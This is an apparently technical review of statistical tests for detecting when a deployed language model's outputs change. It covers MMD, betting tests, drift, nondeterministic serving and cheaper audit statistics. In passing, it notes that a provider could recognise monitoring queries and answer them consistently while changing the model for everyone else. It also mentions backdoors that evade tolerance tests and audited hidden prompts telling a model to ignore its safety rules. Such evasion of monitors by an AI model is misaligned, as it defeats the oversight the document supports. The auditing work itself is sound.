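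In simulations with 1,000 reference outputs, a window of 25 and target run lengths from 128 to 1,024, this method came within about 1% of the target. The scan B-statistic's formula missed the target by 20% to 25% on average. For one distribution, the scan B-statistic's run length was about 30% too long at the shortest target and 30% too short at the longest. On tissue scans from different hospitals, the calibrated detector had an average run length of 4,949 against a target of 5,000, and it detected scans from a new hospital after an average of 53 observations.

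Cobb and colleagues' detector used every pair of outputs, while the scan B-statistic subsampled the reference in blocks as short as the window. In the same experiment, their delays were nearly identical on all four problems when both had the same run length. With a window of only 25, sampling noise in the window probably outweighed any gain from a better use of the reference.

Full MMD is also practical here. Each new output is compared only with the reference and the current window, so the work per output is proportional to the size of the reference. The simulation is a bigger obstacle at long run lengths. Cobb and colleagues used 25,000 artificial streams for run lengths of about 1,000, and 100,000 streams for run lengths of 5,000. At the second ratio, a run length of 30 million would take about 600 million streams, so a company with very heavy traffic would have to test less often or use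 a theoretical threshold.

### Testing by betting

A team that checks an ordinary p-value every hour and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will eventually stop even if nothing has changed. In *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, Shekhar and Ramdas proposed a test that can be checked at any time without this problem. It represents monitoring as a series of bets that the model has changed.

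The gambler starts with $1. Each round uses one new reference output x and one recent output y. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a function f with values between 0 and 1 and a fraction b of the money to stake. The round then multiplies the money by

$$1 + b\,\big(f(y) - f(x)\big).$$

If the model has not changed, f(x) and f(y) have the same average, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often the team checks it. In the MMD version, f comes from the witness function estimated from earlier rounds, so the gambler bets on whatever has recently looked different.

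In the refusal example, f is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 15%, the gambler wins 13.5% of rounds, loses 8.5% and breaks even in the rest. The best strategy is to stake 23% of the money each round. The money then grows by about 0.57% a round and reaches $20 after about 520 rounds. That is fewer than the 680 outputs per period that the fixed test needs, but a real monitor would take longer because it has to learn what to bet on.

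The betting test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, a strict guarantee of the kind the rising threshold gives Online RFF-MMD. An average run length of 10,000 is a weaker guarantee, because it allows a false alarm roughly every 10,000 observations for as long as monitoring continues. But most changes come long after monitoring starts, and losses built up before then can delay the betting test's detection. A gambler who stakes 23% in every round while nothing has changed loses about 0.48% a round. After 10,000 such rounds, it would take another 8,300 rounds of winning just to get back to $1. A more cautious strategy loses less, but the gambler can still have less than $1 when the change comes.

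One remedy is to reset the money to $1 whenever it falls below that, which turns the bet into a CUSUM. Flynn and Yoo's analysis relies on a theorem of Lorden that applies here too. If a single game with a fixed strategy reaches the alarm level with probability at most α, then the average run length with resets is at least 1/α. With an alarm at $10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000 rounds, and the rise in refusals takes about 1,600 rounds to detect. The team can still check the money at any time, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee and gets a lower bound on the average run length instead.

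The test also uses up one reference output per round. If a monitor instead draws repeatedly from the same 10,000 stored outputs, it tests whether recent outputs match that particular collection. If 10.5% of the collection are refusals and the model's true rate is 10%, a test that runs long enough will eventually detect the difference and raise a false alarm. Flynn and Yoo's CUSUM has the same problem when its reference pool is finite, although its tolerance can cover the error, much as a tolerance test for language models allows for harmless differences.

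### Slow drift and the choice of reference

So far, every change has been sudden. Suppose instead that a model's refusal rate rises by half a percentage point a week, from 10% to 36% over a year. A monitor that compares each week with the week before measures an MMD of only about 0.007. It would need about 58,000 outputs a week to detect the first increase at a 5% significance level with 80% power. A monitor that still compares with the original outputs measures a difference of five percentage points after ten weeks, which it can detect at the same level and power with 680 outputs from each period. With a sliding reference, the weekly differences don't accumulate, because each week's outputs become the reference for the next.

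NEWMA can miss slow drift by design, because its slow average follows the model. Whether OKAFF can miss it too depends on how the user sets the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed band around the initial average similarity, a slow change in that similarity eventually leaves the band. But Jiang and Bodenham also offer a band that moves with the statistic, for streams with several changes or few early observations, and that band can follow a slow drift without detecting it.

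Online RFF-MMD and MMDEW are better at detecting gradual change because they keep the whole history since the last alarm. If a behaviour changes at a steady rate, the average over recent outputs differs from the average over all earlier ones by half of the total change, wherever the split falls. In the refusal example, the detector measures a five-point difference after 20 weeks, when the total change is ten points. After an alarm, however, both detectors discard the older outputs. If nobody acts on the alarm, they compare later outputs with those of the changed model.

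A frozen reference, such as a sample from the day the team approved the model, does not have this problem. It also lets the team check whether users still get the behaviour it approved, which is usually what matters to the team. Cobb and colleagues kept the reference fixed for a similar reason, to detect departures from a model's training data. A fixed reference also makes the false-alarm rate easier to calibrate, because the simulation can use the same outputs as the monitor.

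A frozen reference has to be large, and it keeps triggering alarms after a change the team has accepted, such as a planned update. The team then has to collect a new reference and recalibrate the threshold. If the team keeps the old references, it can still measure how far the model has moved from its first version over several accepted updates.

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun describe a version of Online RFF-MMD that combines a frozen reference with the dyadic splits by adding stored reference outputs to the earlier side of every comparison. This helps when a change comes soon after monitoring starts, before the stream has enough outputs to establish a baseline. But the earlier side also includes all the new outputs before each split, so once there are a million of those, a reference of 10,000 makes up about 1% of that side. To keep measuring drift from the original reference, the monitor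 must also compare recent blocks with the reference alone, and its threshold must account for these extra comparisons.

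## When does an alarm mean that the model has changed?

A reference sample frozen on the day a team approves a model contains answers to that day's questions. If users later ask about other things, recent outputs will differ from the reference even though the model is the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several causes of drift: updates to the model, new kinds of prompts, different users, and changes in the documents that a service retrieves. All of these can set off the same alarm, as can outputs that depend on one another and small variations in how the hardware computes a reply.

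### When users ask about different things

Suppose a model refuses 5% of programming questions and 25% of medical ones. If the medical share of all questions rises from a quarter to a half, the overall refusal rate rises from 10% to 15%. For a kernel that registers only refusals, MMD is about 0.071, the same as if the model had become more cautious, and a test with 680 outputs per period raises an alarm 80% of the time.

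If a share δ of the traffic moves from topic A to topic B, MMD is δ times the MMD between the model's outputs on the two topics, just as in the case of a faulty server. A kernel on sentence embeddings is more sensitive to this shift than the refusal kernel, because it also depends on what a reply is about. If the MMD between programming and medical replies is 0.8, moving a quarter of the traffic from one topic to the other gives an MMD of 0.2, and about 200 outputs per period are enough to detect it.

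A change in traffic can also hide a change in the model. Suppose medical questions fall from half of traffic to a quarter, while the model starts refusing 45% of them instead of 25%. It refuses 15% of all questions before and after, so the refusal kernel's MMD stays at zero.

Probe prompts avoid the problem because the monitor chooses them. But they can miss changes in how the model answers other questions. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a provider could recognise a monitor's queries and keep its answers to them consistent while changing the model for everyone else. Drawing the probe prompts from past traffic makes them more representative and harder to recognise.

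With live traffic, the monitor has to compare answers to similar questions. It can compute MMD separately within each topic, combine the results with fixed weights, and shuffle outputs only within topics. Alternatively, it can discard reference outputs until their mix of topics matches recent traffic. A reference of 10,000 outputs, 2,500 of them medical, shrinks to 5,000 if half of the recent questions are medical and to about 2,800 if 90% are. Multiplying the output kernel by a factor that is 1 for two outputs on the same topic and 0 otherwise is not enough, because each topic still counts in proportion to its share of the traffic. In the first example, this factor raises MMD from 0.071 to about 0.31, although the model has not changed.

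Real questions seldom fall into such neat groups. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, let the user name a context that may change freely, such as the time of day, and test only whether outputs have changed given that context. For a chat service, the context could be an embedding of the prompt. The test has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the recent contexts, for example a quarter of them.
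2. For each of these contexts, estimate the mean embedding of the reference outputs and of the recent outputs, using weighted averages in which outputs with similar contexts count most.
3. Average the squared distance between the two estimates over the contexts set aside.
4. Train a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that an output with context c is a recent one. Relabel each output as recent with probability e(c), recompute the average, and repeat many times to obtain a p-value.

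Relabelling replaces the ordinary shuffle, which would give both groups the same mix of contexts. In the first example, with samples of equal size, e(c) is 2/3 for medical questions and 0.4 for programming questions. The relabelled "recent" group is therefore half medical on average, like the real one.

In Cobb and Van Looveren's simulations, even a slight narrowing of the contexts gave the ordinary MMD test far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept its false alarm rate at the intended level. They also tested photographs, using an image classifier's predictions for six classes as the context. With the photographs, discarding reference images to match the mix of contexts no longer controlled false alarms, because it relied on poor estimates of how common each context was. The context-aware test did control them, and it was more powerful than ordinary MMD when only one or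 two of the six classes had changed and equally powerful when three or more had.

None of these experiments used language-model outputs. A prompt embedding has hundreds of coordinates instead of six, so few reference prompts may be close to any given recent one. The test also can't detect a change in answers on a topic that nobody asked about in the reference period. It works best when the context does not depend on the model. If a worse model makes users rephrase their questions, conditioning on the rephrased questions hides part of the decline.

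### Outputs that depend on one another

The permutation test requires outputs to be exchangeable when nothing has changed. The turns of one conversation are not exchangeable, because they all fall in the same period, whereas shuffling scatters them across both periods being compared.

Suppose a monitor collects 1,000 outputs per period from 100 conversations of ten turns each, and refusals in any two turns of the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the measured refusal rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times its value for independent outputs. Shuffling individual outputs does not reproduce this extra variance, so a test with a nominal level of 5% raises a false alarm about 31% of the time.

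False alarms also become more common when one user sends hundreds of similar requests in a day, or when a cache returns stored answers to repeated questions. If every reply appears five times within its period, the false-alarm rate is about 38%. Dependence between the two periods instead reduces the test's power. For example, if the same users are equally active in both periods, the two samples resemble each other more than shuffled samples do.

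Measured false-alarm rates can be even higher. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) applied an MMD permutation test to samples of 500 draws, some from a Gibbs sampler, whose successive draws resemble each other. At a 5% level, the test raised a false alarm 53% of the time when one sample came from the sampler and 68% when both did, compared with 4% when the draws were independent.

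Dependence between outputs can inflate some subsampled estimates much more than the full estimate. The linear-time estimator compares neighbouring outputs, so if the log is sorted by conversation, most of its pairs come from the same conversation and are unusually similar. At a refusal rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, this raises the estimate of squared MMD by about 0.108, more than 20 times the 0.005 that a real rise to 15% would produce. The full estimate rises by only about 0.001, because fewer than 1% of its within-period pairs share a conversation. A monitor that subsamples should therefore shuffle the outputs before pairing them, or skip pairs from the same conversation.

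The simplest way to restore the test's level is to keep one random output per conversation, or per user if users return often. Chwialkowski and colleagues call this kind of thinning wasteful. In the example, detecting the rise in refusals from 10% to 15% would take 680 conversations per period, compared with about 250 for a test that used all ten turns correctly.

Block permutation keeps all the turns and shuffles whole conversations between the periods. In *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), classical tests that ignored clusters had false-alarm rates of 9% to 14% at a nominal 5%. Permutation that accounted for the clusters reduced the rates to at most 6.4%, within simulation error. The paper compared means, but the argument does not depend on the statistic. *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (2025) uses block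 permutation with MMD on measurements at neighbouring locations.

The number of blocks limits how strong the evidence can be. If all outputs from one day depend on one another, for example because of the news, the blocks have to be days. With three days per period, there are only 20 ways to divide the six days into two equal groups, and swapping the groups leaves MMD unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20 = 10%. The test therefore can't raise an alarm at the 5% level, however many outputs each day contains. With four days per period, the minimum p-value is 2.9%.

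The wild bootstrap suits streams without clear blocks. For dependent data, Chwialkowski and colleagues replace its independent random signs with a random series that changes slowly:

$$W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where the ε's are independent standard normal variables and ℓ sets how long the series remembers its past. Neighbouring outputs get similar multipliers, so the simulated estimates keep the dependence that shuffling destroys. With ℓ = 20, the best version reduced the false-alarm rates of 53% and 68% to 5% and 6%.

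The wild bootstrap discards no outputs, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the dependence between outputs fades as the time between them grows. The second condition fails if a user returns every Monday with the same request. On synthetic sounds with 500 to 1,500 observations in total, the wild bootstrap raised false alarms 11% to 15% of the time, compared with at least 96% for the permutation test. Zakharov and colleagues consider the wild bootstrap relevant to the embeddings of successive tokens, where the dependence is mostly local.

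### Harmless variation in serving

A fixed model can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the hardware splits long sums into parts. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A difference that small can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

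In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. After they rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 completions were identical, though generation was slower. They call varying load the main reason nearly all endpoints are nondeterministic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Chauvin and colleagues note that successive requests may also reach different kinds of graphics processor.

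Random sampling usually produces far more variation than this, and a steady mixture of batch sizes and processors is part of the output distribution. An alarm becomes likely when the mixture changes, for example when the reference comes from a quiet Sunday and the recent outputs from a busy Monday. Suppose the resulting MMD is 0.005. By the cautious calculation for a behaviour that starts at 50%, detecting it takes about 312,000 outputs per period. A monitor that sends 250 probe prompts an hour would need 52 days to collect them, but a company with a million outputs a day would get an alarm almost every time it compared the two days.

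Such an alarm is correct, since the outputs have changed, but few people would want to act on it. Chauvin and colleagues' method can't distinguish infrastructure changes from model updates either. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in outputs because it can affect the reproducibility of research. A team deciding whether to wake an engineer at night needs a less sensitive criterion.

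One option is to measure how much an unchanged endpoint varies. The team collects many batches from a model it knows has not changed, at different hours and on all the hardware in use, and computes MMD between pairs of batches. It then raises an alarm only when a new value exceeds nearly all of these. If the values are exchangeable, a new one exceeds all of 19 earlier ones with probability 5%, and all of 99 with probability 1%. Values that share a batch are not independent, so the 190 pairs formed from 20 batches give far less information than 190 independent values would.

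Chauvin and colleagues did something similar with a statistic based on token probabilities. For each of five open-weight models, they ran 1,000 tests of the original model against itself, mixing their own prompts with random user requests to imitate a busy server. For the 189 live endpoints, they had no version known to be unchanged, so they compared each endpoint with its own history. They flagged a change only if the statistic was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The minimum kept very stable endpoints from triggering alarms over tiny shifts.

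An outsider's calibration can fail if the provider changes the model while the monitor is collecting its baseline, because the change then becomes part of what counts as normal. Running an open-weight model on one's own machines prevents this, but those machines may vary less than the provider's.

### Testing for a change larger than ε

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) calculates an effect size, which measures how far the outputs have moved, separately from the p-value. A tolerance test builds the effect size into the hypothesis by testing whether MMD exceeds a limit ε that the team chose in advance, rather than whether MMD is zero.

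Shuffling can't set the threshold for this test, because it simulates two identical distributions rather than two distributions ε apart. By the triangle inequality, the biased estimate of MMD can't exceed the true MMD by more than the sampling error, so adding ε to Gretton and colleagues' distribution-free threshold gives a valid test. With 10,000 outputs per period and a significance level of 5%, their threshold is 0.049, so a team that tolerates an MMD of 0.05 would raise an alarm at 0.099.

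Tolerating changes of up to ε requires more outputs, because only the part of a change beyond ε counts as evidence. If a team accepts a rise of two percentage points in refusals, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 1,500 outputs per period instead of 680, even with a threshold based on the bell curve.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, combined tolerance with testing by betting. Their test sends each prompt to the original model and to the current one, and a scoring function rates both replies between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier rounds, looks for a difference between the two sets of scores. If b is the original model's score and b′ the current model's, each round multiplies the gambler's money by

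$$\frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The distance between two models is defined as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network in the chosen class can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The gambler therefore can't expect to make money, and the chance that the betting test ever raises a false alarm stays within the limit, here 5%.

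To evaluate the strict version of the test (ε = 0), the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe replies and saved ten checkpoints of each. The test compared toxicity scores in batches of 100. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for more distant ones. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for up to 4,000 prompts.

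Richter and colleagues chose a tolerance, ε, by measuring a change that an auditor might accept. Changing Llama 3's temperature, output length and cut-off for improbable tokens produced a distance of 0.0038. With ε at that value and 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 they had finetuned on unrelated tasks, in all 24 repetitions. One of these versions was more toxic than a model that others had deliberately trained to refuse less. Detection became rarer as ε approached a version's estimated distance from the original. In each of two settings where ε was above that distance, 3 of the 24 repetitions raised an alarm. With a true false-alarm rate of 5%, three or more alarms would occur in any one setting about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the test.

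A second experiment scored translations. The tolerance was about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt. With this tolerance, the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23 8B, a much better translator, in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

Richter and colleagues used this "neural net distance", but their construction also works for MMD, which is likewise the largest gap between two averages over a class of functions. Suppose the kernel's values never exceed 1, and a gambler stakes a fraction b of the money, below one half, on a function from MMD's class. If MMD is at most ε, the money grows on average by a factor of at most 1 + bε per round. Dividing each round's growth factor by 1 + bε therefore turns the MMD betting test into a tolerance test.

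MMD would have a practical advantage here because it needs no training and its sampling error is easy to estimate. The researchers' estimates of the neural net distance for heavily altered models kept rising with more training data, up to the full set of prompts, so the same ε can correspond to different amounts of change at different sample sizes. MMD's scale depends on the kernel, however, so a team should choose ε as Richter and colleagues did, by measuring MMD for changes that the team would accept.

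A test with a tolerance can also miss a rare but serious fault. In the earlier example, a faulty server that handles 0.8% of requests produces an overall MMD of 0.0024, which is below almost any practical ε. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which affect only special inputs.

### From an alarm to a cause

After an alarm on live traffic, a team can send some of the reference period's prompts to the current model. If the new answers differ from the stored ones by more than the tolerance, a change in what users ask can't explain that difference. The next step is to find out which prompts are affected and which behaviour has changed.

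With probe prompts, the largest per-prompt terms of squared MMD indicate which prompts to investigate. These terms are rarely conclusive alone, because each rests on few outputs. With 25 prompts, testing each at the 0.2% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the monitor has ten outputs per prompt from each period, a prompt that drew no refusals in the first period must draw at least eight in the second to reach that level. It is better to rank the prompts by their terms, collect perhaps 100 new outputs for each of the top few, and test only those prompts. The test needs new outputs because the old ones determined the ranking.

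The witness function ranks outputs instead of prompts. When estimating it from the samples, the team should leave out each output's similarity to itself. Reading the outputs at both ends of the ranking may show, for example, that recent replies are shorter or contain more warnings. But the function only scores the outputs, so someone still has to work out what the top-ranked ones have in common.

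*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a different kind of witness function. In one version of the monitor, a language model proposes yes/no questions about the data. The monitor then bets on the questions whose answers seem to have changed, using 30 earlier observations as a baseline. When the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%, this version arrived at questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. It detected the change faster than the version that used only embeddings.

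Zhou and colleagues then applied the monitors to clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Here the embedding version detected the change faster, probably because the update had altered the notes' whole structure. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful. The answers showed that doctors less often had to reorganise a draft or delete irrelevant material, which agreed with the doctors' reports that the update was an improvement. They warn that such questions may pick out something that merely accompanies the real cause. In one of their image experiments, birds with white crowns became more common, and the monitor sometimes used a question about dark crowns instead.

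The update to the clinical notes would have set off an MMD alarm just as a harmful one would, because MMD doesn't distinguish improvement from harm. Even its size is only moderately related to differences in accuracy. To decide whether users are worse off, someone has to grade outputs. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built this grading into a monitoring system and tested it on image classifiers and synthetic data. MMD is one of three signals the system uses to infer the kind of drift. The system then requests correct labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. If that limit is too high, the system stops relying on the model's predictions and moves towards restoring an earlier version or retraining.

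The same check is practical for a language model. If people grade 100 randomly chosen recent replies and find four bad ones, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 9% of recent replies are bad. If that rate is acceptable, the team can leave the model running while it investigates. Otherwise, it has to grade more replies or restore the previous version.

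## Do other statistics find the same changes for less?

When a monitor sends its own probe prompts, every output costs money, and subsampling the comparisons afterwards doesn't reduce that cost. Saving money requires fewer or shorter outputs. Since 2025, several groups have proposed statistics that use only one word per output or one output per prompt, and three papers compare such statistics directly with Gao and colleagues' Hamming MMD test.

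### A benchmark of graded changes

TinyChange, a benchmark from the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, measures how small a change a method can detect. It includes 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, or 290 versions in total. For each model, 20 versions were finetuned on between 1 and 512 chat examples. Half of these versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Another 22 had between 0.1% and 100% of their weights removed by pruning, and the other 16 had random noise added to every weight.

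The researchers compared three methods, each with ten outputs per prompt from the original model and ten from the altered one. The Hamming MMD test used 25 prompts and 50-token outputs at temperature 1. A benchmark test used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compared the accuracy on each. For their own method, the researchers sent the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. The ROC AUC in the table is the probability that a method's statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

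| Method | Outputs per period | ROC AUC | Yearly cost, one output per prompt each hour | Yearly cost, full sample each hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | 250 | 0.670 | $146 | about $1,460 |
| Algebra questions | 1,000 | 0.878 | $332 | about $3,320 |
| First-token probabilities | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 | about $1.40 |

The published costs, in the fourth column, are based on GPT-4.1 prices. Judging by the token counts, they cover one output per prompt each hour, so the monitor takes ten hours to collect a new sample. Renewing the whole sample every hour would cost ten times as much. Either way, MMD costs about 1,000 times as much as the first-token method.

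The methods also differed greatly in sensitivity. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as reliable, MMD reliably detected pruning only when half of the weights were removed. The method based on algebra questions detected the removal of one weight in 16, and the one based on first-token probabilities detected the removal of one in 1,024, the smallest amount in the benchmark. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA finetuning, probably because it changes the weights so little. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary finetuning.

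### Probabilities instead of sampled words

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the token the model picked. These log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the monitor averages them over several requests in each period. If aᵢ is the average for token i in the reference period and bᵢ the average in the recent one, the statistic is

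$$S = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} |a_i - b_i|,$$

where V is the number of different tokens that appear in the lists. If a token is missing from one list, the monitor uses the lowest value in that list. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 50% to 52%. A monitor that uses only sampled words needs about 9,800 outputs per period to detect this at a 5% significance level with 80% power. If the monitor can read the token's log-probability, which moves from −0.69 to −0.65, ten requests per period are enough, provided the log-probability normally varies by less than about 0.03.

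The gain comes from using log-probabilities and has little to do with the formula. If S used the square root of the sum of squared differences, it would be an MMD with a linear kernel on the lists of log-probabilities. A team with access to log-probabilities could therefore keep using MMD and get much of the same benefit.

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, and of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

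The method also uses only the first token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which leaves the first token unchanged. They consider such changes rare.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues looked for a method that needs only the text of the reply. Their method, Border Input Tracking, uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score. At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, so a tiny change in the scores can change which of the two it picks.

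For two competing tokens, the paper's general formula for the evidence in one output reduces to

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\tau^2}\,p(1-p),$$

where δ is the change in the gap between the two scores, τ is the temperature and p is the probability of one of the tokens. Take δ = 0.01 and assume that the monitor knows the old probabilities. With a tie, p is one half, and detecting the change takes about 250,000 outputs at temperature 1 but only 2,500 at temperature 0.1. If the scores are 1 apart, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect and raises the number from about 310,000 to 14 million, because the model now almost never picks the weaker token. As the temperature approaches zero, the evidence grows without limit for a tie and vanishes otherwise.

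Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and small variations in serving then determine which of the nearly equal tokens is chosen. To find prompts where this happens, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference.

The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in one period and not in the other. It needs more samples from the recent period than Chauvin and colleagues took. With two equally likely tokens, three answers from an unchanged model are all the same a quarter of the time, so a monitor with five such prompts would raise a false alarm in 76% of its tests. Eight answers per prompt would bring this below 5%. For their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead set a threshold on the total variation distance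 (half the sum of the absolute differences between token frequencies), averaged over the prompts. For one prompt with two possible answers, an MMD with an exact-match kernel is √2 times this distance, so here too the improvement comes from the choice of prompts.

On an extended TinyChange with nine models, five prompts with three answers each gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The AUC was still 0.87 when the change was one step of finetuning. MMD at temperature 0 reached only 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The $2.20 covers a complete test every hour, and at that rate log-probabilities would cost about $1.40 a year, not $0.14.

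The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one suitable prompt on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how long they searched and whether they included models that reason before answering. The method fails if the provider hides that reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too. Suitable prompts rarely carry over between models, so the monitor has to search for new ones after each change it accepts. On the endpoints in the study, the initial search and reference samples cost less than a cent.

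In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The earlier log-probability study found 0.86, though on different endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model. A Hamming MMD test would very probably have detected that change too. The trial counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it provides little evidence of how quickly the method could detect a change.

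### Ranking replies with a local copy

An auditor of an open-weight model can generate reference outputs on its own machines and pay the provider only for the outputs under test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, used this to get by with one paid output per prompt:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the API once, and generate 100 replies to each with the local model.
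2. Score every reply. At each position, the local model orders all tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' places in that order.
3. For each prompt, find the fraction of local replies that score lower than the API's reply, breaking ties at random.
4. Test whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the two models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to have any rank among the local replies. If quantization makes improbable tokens more common, too many of the API's replies will rank near the top.

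Zhu and colleagues compared this test with Hamming MMD at 100 paid outputs each. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would have an average power of 0.05.

| Altered model | Rank test | Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
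| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |

The rank test did better than MMD on 4-bit models, and neither test worked well on 8-bit ones. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. On programming prompts, however, MMD did better for the 4-bit Gemma and the 8-bit Llama.

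The comparison limited the number of paid outputs but not the number of free ones. The rank test used 10,000 local replies, while the MMD test apparently used ten per prompt, or 100 in total. An unlimited reference sample would have helped the MMD test about as much as doubling both samples. The MMD test also compared characters, which had greatly reduced its power in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Some of the rank test's lead may therefore come from the way the researchers set up the MMD test.

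But a missing character can distort a position-by-position comparison by shifting every character after it. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each Mistral reply, and the MMD test raised an alarm every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test raised an alarm 21% of the time, close to the rank test's 19%.

A team without a local copy of the model can't use the rank test in this form. But the ranks stay uniform for an unchanged model whichever scoring function is used, so a team monitoring a closed model could store 100 replies per prompt and score them with an open-weight model. Nobody appears to have measured how much power this would lose. An auditor who shares the provider's random seed could check individual tokens instead of distributions, which is how *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes its approach from both of these tests.

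### Word counts and one-word answers

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of outputs using a single number per output. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For word count, this might be the difference between the shares of replies with at most 100 words, if no other length gives a bigger difference. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied the test to features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary in invented reviews, news stories and tweets.

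The researchers mixed texts from two old OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor, to find the smallest shift in the mixture that the test could detect. Using word count, the test detected a shift of three percentage points in 97% of comparisons with 11,000 texts per sample, and a two-point shift in 84% with 22,000. Word count suited this pair because the successor's texts were more than two and a half times as long on average. The samples also don't seem to have been independent. At a one-point shift, the alarm rate was 0% for every feature the researchers tested, when chance alone should have produced about 5%. Neighbouring mixtures probably shared most of their texts.

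Dima and colleagues did not test MMD. The closest statistic they tested was a sentence embedding reduced to one dimension. It did worse than word count, but the reduction discards most of what a kernel on the full embedding would use. The only direct comparison is in Zhu and colleagues' paper, where a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the log-rank scores was worse than MMD at detecting quantization but better at detecting the hidden system prompts. The test pooled the scores from all prompts and almost never raised a false alarm, which suggests that its threshold was too strict.

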